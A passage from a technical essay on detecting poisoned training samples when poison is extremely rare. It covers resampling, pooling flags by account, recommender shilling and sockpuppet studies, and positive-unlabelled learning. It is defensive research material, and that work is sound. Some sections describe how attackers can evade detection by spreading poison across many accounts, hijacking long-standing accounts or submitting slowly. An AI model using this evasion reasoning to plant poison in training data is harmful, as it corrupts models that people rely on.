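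Intharah and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with six kinds of model on 110 datasets. SMOTE ran on 106 of the datasets, which gave 636 pairs of dataset and model. Whether it helped depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. When a detector flags more of both classes, G-mean rises if recall gains proportionally more than specificity loses. In the running example, a detector with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% has a G-mean of 0.71 and a precision of 50%. If the developer lowers the threshold until recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%, G-mean rises to 0.94 while precision falls to 1.8%. A study that reports only G-mean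 would show a large improvement and omit the drop in precision.

AUROC and AUPRC depend on the ranking, not the threshold. SMOTE did better in no more than half of the pairs on either measure, and its median gain in AUROC was zero. With random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned threshold gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE, partly because Intharah and colleagues chose the threshold to maximise G-mean. Class weights did not differ significantly from SMOTE with either model in G-mean, AUROC, AUPRC or the accuracy of the probabilities.

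Medical studies reached similar conclusions. According to Intharah and colleagues, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression models trained with random undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE and no correction. None of the three corrections raised AUROC, and shifting the decision threshold improved the balance between recall and false alarms just as much as they did. All three also made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome.

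Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to other machine-learning models in simulations. In every scenario, models without an imbalance correction were calibrated at least as well as corrected models, and recalibration could not always fix the corrected ones. In another study, of 1,566 models developed from four health databases, random resampling generally did not raise AUROC. These studies are good evidence against resampling when a developer needs probabilities. They are weaker evidence about detectors that only have to rank the most suspicious samples first, because AUROC gives little weight to the top of the list.

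### Why published results favour new methods

These findings seem to conflict with the many papers that report gains from resampling. Intharah and colleagues audited 76 papers from this literature, 37 of which propose SMOTE or a variant of it. They could compare a proposed method with plain SMOTE on the same datasets in 29 papers. The proposed methods won 1,102 comparisons, tied 100 and lost 293, so they won 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

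Both sides of each comparison had rebalanced the data, so that percentage does not measure the benefit of rebalancing. It is also an unreliable guide to which variant is best, because 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method found their own to be the best overall. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies, the researchers tuned the new method's settings or the amount of resampling on the same data they used for the final evaluation. The win rate also depended on the measure. New methods won 83% of the decided comparisons by AUROC but only 57% (62 of 109) by precision.

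Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that the benefit of rebalancing can depend on how the settings are chosen. When they picked the settings that gave the best test results, SMOTE and its variants beat the unbalanced baseline with every kind of model. The advantage disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost when they picked the settings on separate validation data instead.

Independent tests also find much smaller differences between variants. In Kovács's benchmark, the best method's average AUROC was 0.003 to 0.009 above plain SMOTE's. Intharah and colleagues reran SMOTE and nine simple variants on 42 tasks. With random forests and gradient boosting, no variant's median AUROC or AUPRC differed from SMOTE's by more than 0.002. A developer who oversamples therefore has little reason to search for a better variant.

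The original papers also seldom tested simpler alternatives. Of the 71 studies, only one compared its method with plain class weights and only three with a moved threshold. The study that included class weights was preregistered and found its new method no better than class weights, copying examples or no resampling.

### Tests on resampled data

To measure how a detector performs at the real share of poison, researchers need to test it on data with that share or correct for the difference. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied resampling to a practical problem, and in 46 of them the researchers had also resampled the test data. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 98.9% on a balanced test set, but only 1.8% in the running example.

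Resampling before the split also inflates test scores, and it occurred in 46 papers too. The earlier estimate of 37% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 26% to 48%. All eight studies that Intharah and colleagues found on the effect reported inflated results. In one case, Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) examined more than 20 studies that predicted premature births almost perfectly. The scores fell sharply when the data were split before oversampling.

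### Web attacks at 14,429 to 1

One experiment avoids these errors on data even more imbalanced than the running example's. In *Detecting web attacks using random undersampling and ensemble learners*, Zuech, Hancock and Khoshgoftaar used 13,390,234 records of normal network traffic and 928 of attacks on websites. They pooled three types of attack: password guessing, SQL injection (which inserts database commands through a web form) and cross-site scripting (which adds code to a site that runs in other people's browsers). Attacks made up 0.007% of the records, about a third of the poisoned share in the running example.

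They trained seven kinds of model on 66 traffic features. For each, they tried the original data and seven degrees of undersampling, down to one normal record per attack. They undersampled only the training data and averaged the results over 50 training and test splits. The table shows the results for the original ratio, a moderate ratio and complete balance. Naive Bayes is a simple model that treats the features as independent.

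| Model | AUPRC, original data | AUPRC, 99:1 | AUPRC, 1:1 | AUROC, original data | AUROC, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.002 | 0.521 | 0.232 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.113 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.376 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| CatBoost | 0.322 | 0.377 | 0.089 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.254 | 0.319 | 0.240 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.108 | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
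| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

CatBoost shows the conflict between the two measures most clearly. Complete balance raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93 but cut its AUPRC from 0.32 to 0.09. Its best AUPRC, 0.38, came at a ratio of 99 to 1. A developer who looked only at AUROC would choose complete balance and get a detector with many more false alarms near the top of its list.

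The AUROC figures may not measure how well the models rank attacks above normal records. For logistic regression on the original data, Zuech and colleagues report an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in all 50 measurements, although its AUPRC was about 60 times what guessing would give. These two results would be compatible if, like Galar and colleagues, they calculated AUROC as the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate at a single threshold. CatBoost's 0.63 would then mean that it flagged about a quarter of the attacks with almost no false alarms. Much of the rise to 0.93 would come from flagging more records, which a lower threshold can also do.

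Undersampling can still improve a ranking, as measured by AUPRC. LightGBM learned almost nothing from the original data, but after undersampling to 99 to 1, it had the best AUPRC in the experiment. The imbalance ratio alone can't explain its initial failure, because a single decision tree reached an AUPRC of 0.392 on the same data. Undersampling seems to have solved a problem with how LightGBM trains at its default settings. Class weights or different settings might have solved it too, but Zuech and colleagues did not test class weights.

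The other models were also weaker than they could have been, because Zuech and colleagues limited CatBoost and XGBoost to four trees each and the random forest to five to prevent overfitting. Practitioners often use hundreds. CatBoost's gain at 99 to 1 was also smaller than the standard deviation of its results across the splits, about 0.06. The evidence that complete balance does harm is stronger, because it gave a lower AUPRC than 99 to 1 for all seven models. This also fits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' earlier argument that complete balance can disturb the order of the highest scores.

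### Fraud and intrusion studies

Undersampling looks less favourable in experiments on fraud. Lopez-Ledezma and Velarde (2025), in *Cyber Security Data Science*, used a dataset of real card payments, with 599 legitimate payments for every fraud, and a larger one of simulated mobile payments, with 774 for every fraud. They balanced the training data completely and compared F1 scores on test data that kept the original ratio. Copying the frauds either helped or made no difference. SMOTE usually lowered F1, and undersampling lowered it severely.

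The result for undersampling may be due more to the threshold than to lost information. By the correction formula, a score of 50% after complete undersampling at 774 to 1 corresponds to a 0.13% probability of fraud. If the detectors kept the usual 50% threshold, they would have flagged every payment above that probability, which would have lowered precision even with a perfect ranking. The study therefore shows that complete undersampling works badly with an unadjusted threshold, but not that it necessarily worsens the ranking.

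Lopez-Ledezma and Velarde also tested a *self-paced ensemble*, which trains a series of models and puts increasing emphasis on samples that are hard to classify. It did no better than the best single model:

- On the card payments, an ensemble of 20 XGBoost models had an F1 score of 0.854, against 0.851 for one XGBoost model trained with copied frauds.
- On the simulated payments, an ensemble of 50 decision trees scored 0.902, the same as one tree trained on the original data.

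In a related study, the benefit of rebalancing depended on the model. Haug and Velarde (2025), in *Performance of Machine Learning Classifiers for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Security Applications*, used a slightly different version of the card data. They chose a self-paced ensemble for XGBoost, but it made a neural network worse. Copying the frauds greatly raised the neural network's precision and lowered its recall, which is the opposite of what balancing usually does, and they do not explain why. Both studies found that results vary from case to case, but they share an author and a dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups. Haug and Velarde's other dataset is of little use for studying rare attacks, since about four fifths of its records are attacks.

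The intrusion study by Shanmugam and colleagues, in which harmless traffic is the rare class, adds little evidence. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, EasyEnsemble and RUSBoost both had an F1 score of 0.9997, and a random forest with SMOTE scored 1.0000. These scores are too close to perfect to show which method is better. They may also be easy to reach. If attacks are the positive class for F1, a detector that labels all traffic as an attack scores 0.9995. The table of F1 scores omits ordinary classifiers trained without resampling or weighting, so it can't show how much resampling helped those classifiers.

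Of these experiments, only the one on web attacks has attacks that make up less than 0.1% of the data. It is also the closest to poison detection in purpose, but its attacks were not designed to resemble normal traffic in the 66 features, whereas someone who poisons a dataset can write samples that look ordinary. Each model also trained on about 742 attacks, nearly four times the 200 poisoned samples in the running example.

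### Favourable and unfavourable conditions

Rebalancing is most justified when a detector has failed to learn from the original data, as LightGBM did with the web attacks. The developer can check whether the detector ranks known, held-out poisoned samples above most clean ones. If so, it has learned something, and a lower threshold may be enough. Otherwise, moderate undersampling is quick to try.

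Training that takes a lot of compute is also a good reason to undersample. At 99 to 1, Zuech and colleagues used less than 1% of the normal records, and five of the seven models still had a higher AUPRC than with all of them. The same ratio in the running example would leave 19,800 clean samples. As the earlier calculation showed, this loses little precision in the estimated difference between the class averages, but it keeps only about 20 of the 1,000 texts in the rare language.

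Rebalancing is also useful when nobody can change the threshold, for instance because an older system only returns yes or no. But complete balance is then usually the wrong choice. A developer who wants to flag samples with at least a 5% probability of poison can set the fraction of clean samples to keep, β, so that a score of 50% corresponds to 5%:

β = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

This keeps about 52,600 clean samples, or 263 for each poisoned one. Balancing the classes completely would put the cutoff at 0.02%. For strong models in this situation, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend plain copying because SMOTE and its variants did no better. The developer would then copy each poisoned sample about 19 times instead of discarding clean ones.

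SMOTE needs a varied set of poisoned samples, as explained earlier, and it also does poorly with many features. On five datasets with at least 100 features each, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE outperformed training without resampling in 24 of 30 cases by G-mean but only 9 of 30 by AUPRC. If a detector uses the 768 numbers from a text encoder as features, its data is closer to these datasets than to the small tables in most published tests.

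Resampling helps least when a strong model already ranks the samples well and the developer can choose the threshold. This situation may become more common as models for tables improve. Intharah and colleagues tested TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables that classifies a new table without further training. It ranked samples better than their random forest and gradient boosting models, and SMOTE lowered its AUPRC by a median of 0.032.

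With only 200 known poisoned samples, a developer may be unable to measure which method works best. If the detector finds half of 60 poisoned test samples, the margin of error on its recall is about 13 percentage points either way, so a real improvement of five points could easily be missed. The developer can therefore reasonably start with the original data or moderate undersampling and a threshold set by review capacity, and adopt a more elaborate method only if its advantage is large enough to show in such a small test.

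## Judging accounts instead of single samples

The methods described so far score each sample on its own, ignoring which account it came from. But an attacker with only five accounts has to put many poisoned samples in each, so a developer can add up the evidence within each account and flag accounts instead of samples. Compromised accounts are still rare, at 0.05% of the total, but the developer can now judge each one on 100 samples instead of one.

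### How evidence adds up

The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags on average 1 of the 100 samples in an honest account. In a compromised account, it flags on average 36 of the 40 poisoned samples and 0.6 of the 60 clean ones, about 37 in total. If its errors are independent, an honest account has about a 1 in 13 million chance of getting ten or more flags. A threshold of ten flags would therefore catch all five compromised accounts and almost certainly none of the 9,995 honest ones, even though only 1.8% of the individual flags are correct.

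Bayes' rule shows where the improvement comes from. A sample from a compromised account has a 36.6% chance of a flag, against 1% for a sample from an honest account. If an account has k flags among its 100 samples, then approximately

odds of compromise = (5 / 9,995) · (0.366 / 0.01)^k · (0.634 / 0.99)^(100 − k)

Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is compromised by about 37, and each unflagged sample multiplies them by 0.64. The odds exceed 1 to 1 at 13 flags. The developer sets the threshold slightly lower, at ten, because they do not know that each compromised account contains exactly 40 poisoned samples and want to catch accounts with fewer.

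Flagging accounts also lets the developer remove more poisoned samples from the main model's training data while losing fewer clean ones. If the developer drops everything from the five accounts, this removes all 200 poisoned samples, including the 20 that the detector missed, and only 300 clean samples. Dropping every flagged sample instead would remove 9,998 clean samples and leave those 20 in place.

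Counting an account's flags is a fixed rule, so the developer does not need to train a second detector on accounts, for which five positive examples would be far too few. The many honest accounts are enough to estimate how many flags an account can collect by chance.

### Honest accounts with unusual habits

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors within one account are often related. Suppose ten accounts wrote all 1,000 clean texts in the rare language from the earlier example, and the detector flags half of those texts. Those 500 flags are only a small share of its 9,998 false alarms, so the overall false-positive rate can still be 1%. But each of the ten accounts has about 50 flags, more than the compromised accounts have. Any threshold low enough to catch the compromised accounts therefore also catches these ten, and at a threshold of ten flags, two thirds of the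 flagged accounts are honest.

A milder version of the problem affects the whole dataset. Let c be the correlation between the detector's errors on two samples from the same honest account. The number of flags in an account with n samples then has variance

n · F(1 − F) · [1 + (n − 1)c]

where F is the false-positive rate. With n = 100, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.1 multiplies it by 11. If the false-positive rate varies between honest accounts according to a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates, about 8 honest accounts reach ten flags when c = 0.01 and about 300 do when c = 0.1. With independent errors the expected number was less than 0.001.

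Misses can be correlated too. A detector with 90% recall may find 90% of the poison in every compromised account, or it may find all of the poison in nine accounts out of ten and none in the tenth, because that attacker used a trigger that the detector misses. Pooling makes up for the scattered misses of the first detector but doesn't help the second, which has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five accounts completely.

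Even so, pooling leaves the developer with a much shorter list. Reviewers can read three samples from each of 300 accounts and stay within the capacity of 1,000 samples assumed earlier. The developer can also compare accounts with others in the same language, if there are enough of them to show what is normal.

### Poison spread over many accounts

An attacker who knows that the developer counts flags by account can put fewer poisoned samples in each account. The table shows the expected results for a fixed total of 200 poisoned samples, assuming independent errors and a threshold suited to each case.

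| Compromised accounts | Poisoned samples in each | Threshold in flags | Compromised accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 5 | Under 0.001 |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 32 | 34 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 119 | 2,590 |

Pooling still works well with ten poisoned samples per account. With only one, an account's count of flagged samples mostly reflects chance errors on its other 99 samples, and only about 4% of the flagged accounts in the last row are compromised. But this attacker needs 200 accounts, 40 times as many as before, so counting by account at least makes the attack harder.

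The developer can also pool samples across accounts by something the poisoned samples share. In *Shilling attack detection for recommender systems based on credibility of group users*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2018) look for fake accounts that act together. They sort each product's ratings by time, pick out periods with abnormal ratings, and check which products the suspicious accounts have in common.

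Timing could also help in the running example. If the million samples arrived evenly over a year, the detector would raise about 27 false alarms a day, give or take 5. An attacker who submitted all 200 poisoned samples on one day would push that day's alarms above 200, however many accounts the samples came from. If the attacker spread them over the year, the detector would flag only one more sample every two days, too few to notice against the normal daily variation.

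### Hijacked accounts with a long history

An attacker can also hide poisoned samples among the clean ones that an account's owner has already contributed. Suppose an attacker takes over an account with 10,000 clean samples and adds 40 poisoned ones. An honest account of that size would get about 100 flags, give or take 10, while this one would get about 136. A fixed threshold of ten flags would flag every account of this size, and a threshold of 10% of an account's samples would miss the hijacked one.

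Counting flags in blocks of 100 consecutive samples solves the problem if the attacker works quickly, because one block then contains about 37 flags. Checking more blocks adds few false alarms. Even if all 10,000 accounts had 100 blocks each, independent errors would cause only 0.08 false alarms on average across all of them.

The attacker may work slowly, and the owner may still be using the account. If the attacker adds one poisoned sample for every 99 of the owner's, each block has about two flags instead of one. *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* (Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues, 2018) notes that hijacked accounts are much harder to detect than fake ones because the suspicious activity is mixed with the owner's. The paper also describes an earlier system, COMPA, that looks for sudden changes in an account's behaviour and then checks whether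 many other accounts changed in the same way. The first step suits a hijacked account and also spares honest contributors who have always been unusual. The second step needs a large campaign, and five accounts may be too few to stand out.

Halawa and colleagues tried to predict which accounts would later cause trouble, using data from an online service with hundreds of millions of users. They excluded accounts that the service had already flagged, to avoid learning from accounts under an attacker's control. They also left a gap of at least a week between the behaviour they measured and the labels they trained on, because the service often took days to notice a problem. Their random forest detector used 13 simple features from login records, such as the number of places and networks a user logged in from. They undersampled ordinary accounts only in the training data and kept the real class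 proportions in the test data.

The detector used one week of logins to predict 50.6% of the accounts that the service flagged over the next 30 days, with a precision of 18.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.49%. By the precision formula, these rates correspond to about 460 ordinary accounts for every suspicious one. At the running example's ratio of 1,999 to 1, the detector's precision would be about 5%.

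That is too low for dropping accounts automatically, but a warning of this quality multiplies the odds of compromise by about 100. It is also based on logins rather than the content of the samples, so it may help with accounts that write in a rare language. Their text may look strange to a detector even if they log in like everyone else. The warning would help less with accounts that the attacker created, since these have no earlier owner whose habits could change.

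Precision depended heavily on how long a prediction was given to come true. When Halawa and colleagues counted only accounts flagged within 7 days, precision was 3.2% instead of 18.3%. The service flagged many of the apparent false alarms a little later. Their labels also record what the service considered suspicious, which is not always a proven takeover.

### Two hundred samples, five examples

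Related samples cause trouble in training as well as in counting. If poisoned samples from one account resemble each other with correlation c, then 40 from each of five accounts are worth about

200 / (1 + 39c)

independent samples when the developer estimates an average. At c = 0.1 that is 41 samples, at c = 0.5 it is about 10, and at c = 1, when every poisoned sample in an account is a copy of the same text, it is 5. By Wang's result, going from 200 to 5 makes the typical error in the detector's weights more than six times as large.

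The number could be even lower. If one person runs all five accounts with the same trigger, the accounts form a single *campaign*, and the developer has seen only one attacker.

### Splitting data by account and campaign

A test should measure how well the detector recognises poison from accounts it has never seen. A random split of the samples does not measure this. If the developer holds out a fifth of the samples, each compromised account has about 8 poisoned samples in the test data and 32 in the training data. A detector that merely memorised the five accounts' writing styles could find all the poisoned test samples and still miss the next attacker.

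Splitting by account removes this shortcut, but if accounts in the same campaign share a trigger, the detector can still learn the trigger from one account and find it in another. The developer should therefore keep all accounts from a known campaign on the same side of the split. If nobody knows which accounts belong together, the developer can reasonably group those with near-identical texts or bursts of activity at the same time.

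The data also has to be split by account before any resampling. Otherwise, SMOTE can create a synthetic training sample by interpolating between a text from account A in the training data and one from account B in the test data, which leaks information about B into training. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) splits the data before resampling when it tests SMOTE and its variants. The data used to choose thresholds or recalibrate scores must also be separate from the test accounts.

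Each honest account's texts also need to stay together, in either the training set or the test set. If a detector trains on half of an unusual contributor's texts, labelled clean, it will seldom flag the other half, so the test will understate the number of false alarms among newcomers.

With five compromised accounts, the developer can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat this for each account. If the detector catches all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of compromised accounts it would catch runs from 48% to 100%. That interval assumes the five accounts are unrelated. If they all belong to one campaign, the developer can't use any split of them to measure how well the detector would work against another attacker.

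### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems were judging accounts long before poisoned language models became a concern. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker as someone who controls a subset of users, so the account is the obvious thing to look for. In a *shilling attack*, fake profiles give one product the highest or lowest possible rating and rate other products to look normal.

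Yang, Xu and Cai (2015), in *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, treated this as a class imbalance problem. They used MovieLens 100K, a public dataset in which 943 people rated 1,682 films, and described each profile by 18 features, such as how far its ratings depart from each film's average. Their method, re-scaled AdaBoost, shrinks the total from the earlier rounds before adding each new model's vote:

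f_t = (1 − s_t) · f_(t−1) + α_t · g_t, where s_t = 2 / (t + u)

Here g_t is the new model, α_t is the weight of its vote, and u controls the shrinking. A very large u gives ordinary AdaBoost.

The shrinking is meant to make boosting learn more efficiently and isn't specific to rare classes. Yang and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by generating fake profiles for training, 160 for each of seven types of attack, so the training data had 1,120 fake profiles and only 943 genuine ones. A developer can do this only if they know how the attacker builds profiles, but the generated profiles are more realistic than those SMOTE makes by blending existing ones.

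They tested attacks in which the number of fake profiles was 1.1% to 27.6% of the number of genuine users, or about 10 to 260 accounts. They compared methods on four types of attack, where re-scaled AdaBoost detected more fake profiles than ordinary AdaBoost, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour method. Its detection rate was low for some attacks with few accounts and few ratings in each. It also failed against two attacks in which the fake profiles copy the ratings of influential real users. It had not been trained on either attack, but it did detect other types it had not been trained on, which supports their explanation that the 18 features do not distinguish these copies from genuine profiles.

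Yang and colleagues report almost no false alarms, but every test set contained the same 943 genuine users as the training data. By the rule above, that result is weak evidence of how the method would treat new honest users. As a share of accounts, the smallest attack was also about 20 times as large as the one in the running example.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *A Shilling Attack Detection Method Based on SVM and Target Item Analysis*, combined rebalancing with evidence from groups of accounts. Their method, SVM-TIA, first rebalances the training data with Borderline-SMOTE, which creates synthetic samples near the boundary between the classes. A support vector machine trained on this data produces a rough list of suspect accounts, and the method then examines which products those accounts seem to be targeting. They tested SVM-TIA on MovieLens 100K and presented it as an effective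 alternative to earlier detectors.

A companion paper spells out the second phase. In RD-TIA, which finds its suspects with two statistics instead of a support vector machine, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, proceed as follows when the attacker wants to promote a product:

1. For each product, count how many suspects gave it the highest rating.
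2. If the largest count is above 6, treat that product as a target and everyone on the list who gave it the highest rating as an attacker.
3. Remove those accounts from the list and repeat until no count is above 6.

The second phase clears honest suspects whose tastes differ, but it still flags any who gave the target product top marks. The limit of 6 is based on the view that an attack needs about 20 profiles to have much effect. Five compromised accounts would produce a count of only five, so they would all be cleared unless at least two honest suspects had also given the product top marks. A lower limit would catch the five accounts, but also more groups of honest users who share a favourite film.

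*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests smaller attacks. Its method, STOP, links accounts that have rated the same products and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting network. It first discards honest accounts that have little in common with likely attackers, which is a selective form of undersampling. When fake accounts made up 0.35% to 1.65% of users, STOP usually found all or nearly all of them with a false-positive rate below 1%. A rival method also found every fake account in a simple attack on a larger MovieLens dataset, but its false-positive rate was 6%. It flagged about 350 honest accounts along with the 20 fake ones, so pooling by account does not remove the base-rate problem.

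Feng and colleagues then reduced the number of fake accounts until STOP missed some attacks. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, it missed one of nine attacks that used six fake accounts (0.2% of users) and four of nine that used three (0.1%). In each attack, STOP caught either all the fake accounts or none, as one would expect if accounts in the same attack are effectively a single example. The running example has five fake accounts, which is between three and six, but they make up a smaller share of users than in either set of attacks.

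They argue that attacks this small do little damage because recommendations stayed about as accurate as with clean data. But accuracy is the wrong measure for a targeted attack. Mao and colleagues counted how many real users saw the promoted product and found an effect with only 0.05% of accounts.

### Sockpuppets on Wikipedia

Sockpuppets are accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people. Wikipedia's editors investigate groups of these accounts, and each group may have left only a few short texts. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected 23,610 such investigations and kept the 13,549 with enough data. They tried to recognise each group from the short messages editors write to explain their changes.

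Their test closely follows the rule about splitting. They reserved a tenth of the investigations for testing. In each, they trained the model on the group's most active account, then tested whether it could distinguish messages by the group's other accounts from messages by ordinary editors. Earlier studies trained on a mix of messages from all the accounts, which reveals in advance how the person disguises the other accounts.

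The model learns from many small groups by *meta-learning*, which means learning how to adapt quickly to a new task. With the algorithm they used, Reptile, a copy of a shared model takes five training steps on one group. The shared model's parameters θ then move a fifth of the way towards the copy's new parameters θ′:

θ ← θ + 0.2 · (θ′ − θ)

After training on thousands of groups, the shared model can adapt well to a new group with only a little more training.

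| Training before the new group | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 60% | 70% |
| All earlier groups merged into one dataset | 63% | 51% | 75% |
| Reptile on separate groups | 79% | 69% | 71% |

Merging the groups gave worse results than starting from scratch, apparently because different sockpuppet groups write in different ways. Meta-learning helped even for groups with 10 to 19 positive samples, raising AUROC from 67% to 79%. These results suggest that a developer with records of many past campaigns should keep them separate instead of pooling all the poison into one class. Meta-learning isn't an option for a developer who has seen only one campaign.

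About a third of the test messages came from sockpuppets, and the results imply that the model wrongly flagged between 15% and 20% of the ordinary ones. If it were run on a whole dataset with one poisoned sample in 5,000, about one in a thousand of its flags would be correct. Raszewski and De Kock recommend it only as extra evidence in investigations led by people. In the running example, the developer would most naturally use it after confirming one compromised account and making a short list of others that the same attacker might control.

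## Label errors and poison hidden among the clean samples

So far the developer has known which 200 samples are poisoned. In practice, "clean" usually means only that nobody has found anything wrong with a sample. Suppose the developer has found 120 poisoned samples and missed the other 80, which are labeled "clean" in the training data along with the 999,800 samples that really are clean. The ratio of samples labeled clean to known poisoned samples is then 999,880 / 120, or about 8,332.

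### Missed poison

Suppose the 80 missed samples look just like the 120 known ones and unlike any clean sample. Among samples with such features, 60% have the label "poisoned" and 40% the label "clean", so an unweighted detector's score for all of them tends towards 0.6. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, prove the general rule:

p(labelled poisoned | x) = c · p(poisoned | x)

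Here c is the share of poisoned samples that the developer has found, 0.6. If c does not depend on the features x, the missing labels lower every score by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. A developer who wants to flag samples that are more likely poisoned than clean only has to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

Rebalancing makes the missed samples matter even less. A balanced draw of 120 supposedly clean samples has about a 1% chance of containing one of the 80 missed samples. A draw of 20,000 would contain one or two, compared with 120 known poisoned samples. With a class weight of 8,332, the known poison outweighs the missed poison by about a million to 80, and the score of 0.6 rises above 0.999. BalanceCascade is an exception because, as described earlier, it tends to collect missed poison.

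Poison mislabelled as clean also distorts measurements of a detector's performance. A perfect detector would flag all 200 poisoned samples, but the 80 labelled clean would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be only 60%. A detector that had memorised the wrong labels could look better. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring "false alarms" before using them to compare detectors.

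### Clean samples labelled as poisoned

The opposite error can do far more damage. Suppose one of the 120 samples labeled "poisoned" is actually clean, and is one of the 1,000 texts in the rare language from the earlier example. A detector trained on the original data should give texts in that language a score of about 0.1%, because one in 1,000 is labeled "poisoned". Full oversampling turns the mislabeled text into about 8,300 copies, which outnumber the other 999 texts, and the score rises to 89%. At a threshold of 50%, the detector would flag every text in the language. A class weight of 8,332 has the same effect.

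If one of 1,000 clean texts in a language is mislabelled as poison, undersampling to 120 clean samples will usually leave out the other 999, so the detector's only example of the language is labelled as poison. SMOTE uses the mislabelled text as a starting point for thousands of synthetic poison samples, many of which may lie where real samples are clean.

Correcting the scores for rebalancing brings the 89% back down to 0.1%. That is still about eight times the average, so a developer who reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring samples could spend most of the review on these texts.

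The samples labelled as poisoned are more worth checking than those labelled as clean. Checking all 120 takes perhaps an afternoon, and each error among them counts thousands of times. Finding the 80 missed poisoned samples might mean reading a million texts, and rebalancing largely protects the detector from them anyway.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

*Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the 120 known poisoned samples as positive and the other 999,880 as unlabelled. It assumes the unlabelled samples are a mixture of clean samples and some poison, rather than all clean.

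One use is to estimate how much poison is still hidden. Elkan and Noto hold out some known positives and use their average score as an estimate of c. If the estimate is 0.6, the total number of poisoned samples is about 120 / 0.6 = 200, so about 80 are still hidden. In a simulation with c at 0.2, 20 held-out positives gave an estimate of 0.193.

The estimate assumes that every poisoned sample is unmistakable, which is a strong assumption when poison is rare. In the earlier example, a sample whose features were 1,000 times as common among poisoned samples as among clean ones had only a 17% probability of being poisoned. If all the known poisoned samples were like that one, their average score would be 0.6 × 17%, or about 0.1, and the developer would conclude there were 1,200 poisoned samples instead of 200.

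Elkan and Noto also use c to retrain the detector. They enter each unlabelled sample twice, once as positive with weight w and once as negative with weight 1 − w, where

w = [(1 − c) / c] · [g / (1 − g)]

and g is the first detector's score. With c = 0.6, a sample that scores 0.6 gets w = 1 and counts fully as poison, while one that scores 0.1 gets w = 0.07.

Finding the poison is also harder because the developer is searching the same data that trained the detector. A flexible detector may have memorised the 80 missed samples as clean. Mordelet and Vert (2010), in *A bagging SVM to learn from positive and unlabeled examples*, use a form of under-bagging that guards against memorised labels. They train many classifiers, each on all the known positives and a small random draw of unlabelled samples, and score each unlabelled sample only with classifiers that didn't train on it.

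Their main reason for bagging applies less well here. If a share γ of the unlabelled data is positive, the share in a draw of K samples has a variance of γ(1 − γ)/K. Small draws therefore vary a lot, and averaging can benefit from those that happen to contain few hidden positives. But in the running example γ is 0.008%, so nearly every draw is free of poison. In Mordelet and Vert's own simulation, bagging brought no improvement when the unlabelled data contained no positives. On newsgroup articles and bacterial genes, it performed about as well as a single support vector machine with class weights but trained much faster, taking 13 seconds instead of 227 in one test with ten known positives.

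Other methods change the loss. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, start from an existing formula:

loss = π · P⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − π · P⁻)

P⁺ is the average loss on known positives when they are treated as "positive", P⁻ is their average loss when they are treated as "negative", and U⁻ is the average loss on the unlabelled data when it is treated as "negative". Subtracting π · P⁻, where π is the share of positives, removes the part of U⁻ that comes from hidden positives. The developer has to know or estimate π. Neural networks can overfit until the difference falls below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so the formula replaces negative values with zero. When π is 0.0002, both corrections are tiny and the unlabelled data still dominate. Zavitsanos and Paliouras therefore add a *focal loss*, which multiplies each sample's loss by (1 − p)³,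 where p is the probability the detector gives to the assigned label. If p is 90%, the sample counts a thousandth as much.

They tested this on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of samples were positive, hiding some of the positives at random. The table shows average AUPRC for XGBoost.

| Share of positives with labels | Unlabelled samples treated as negative | Focal positive-unlabelled loss | All labels known |
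|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

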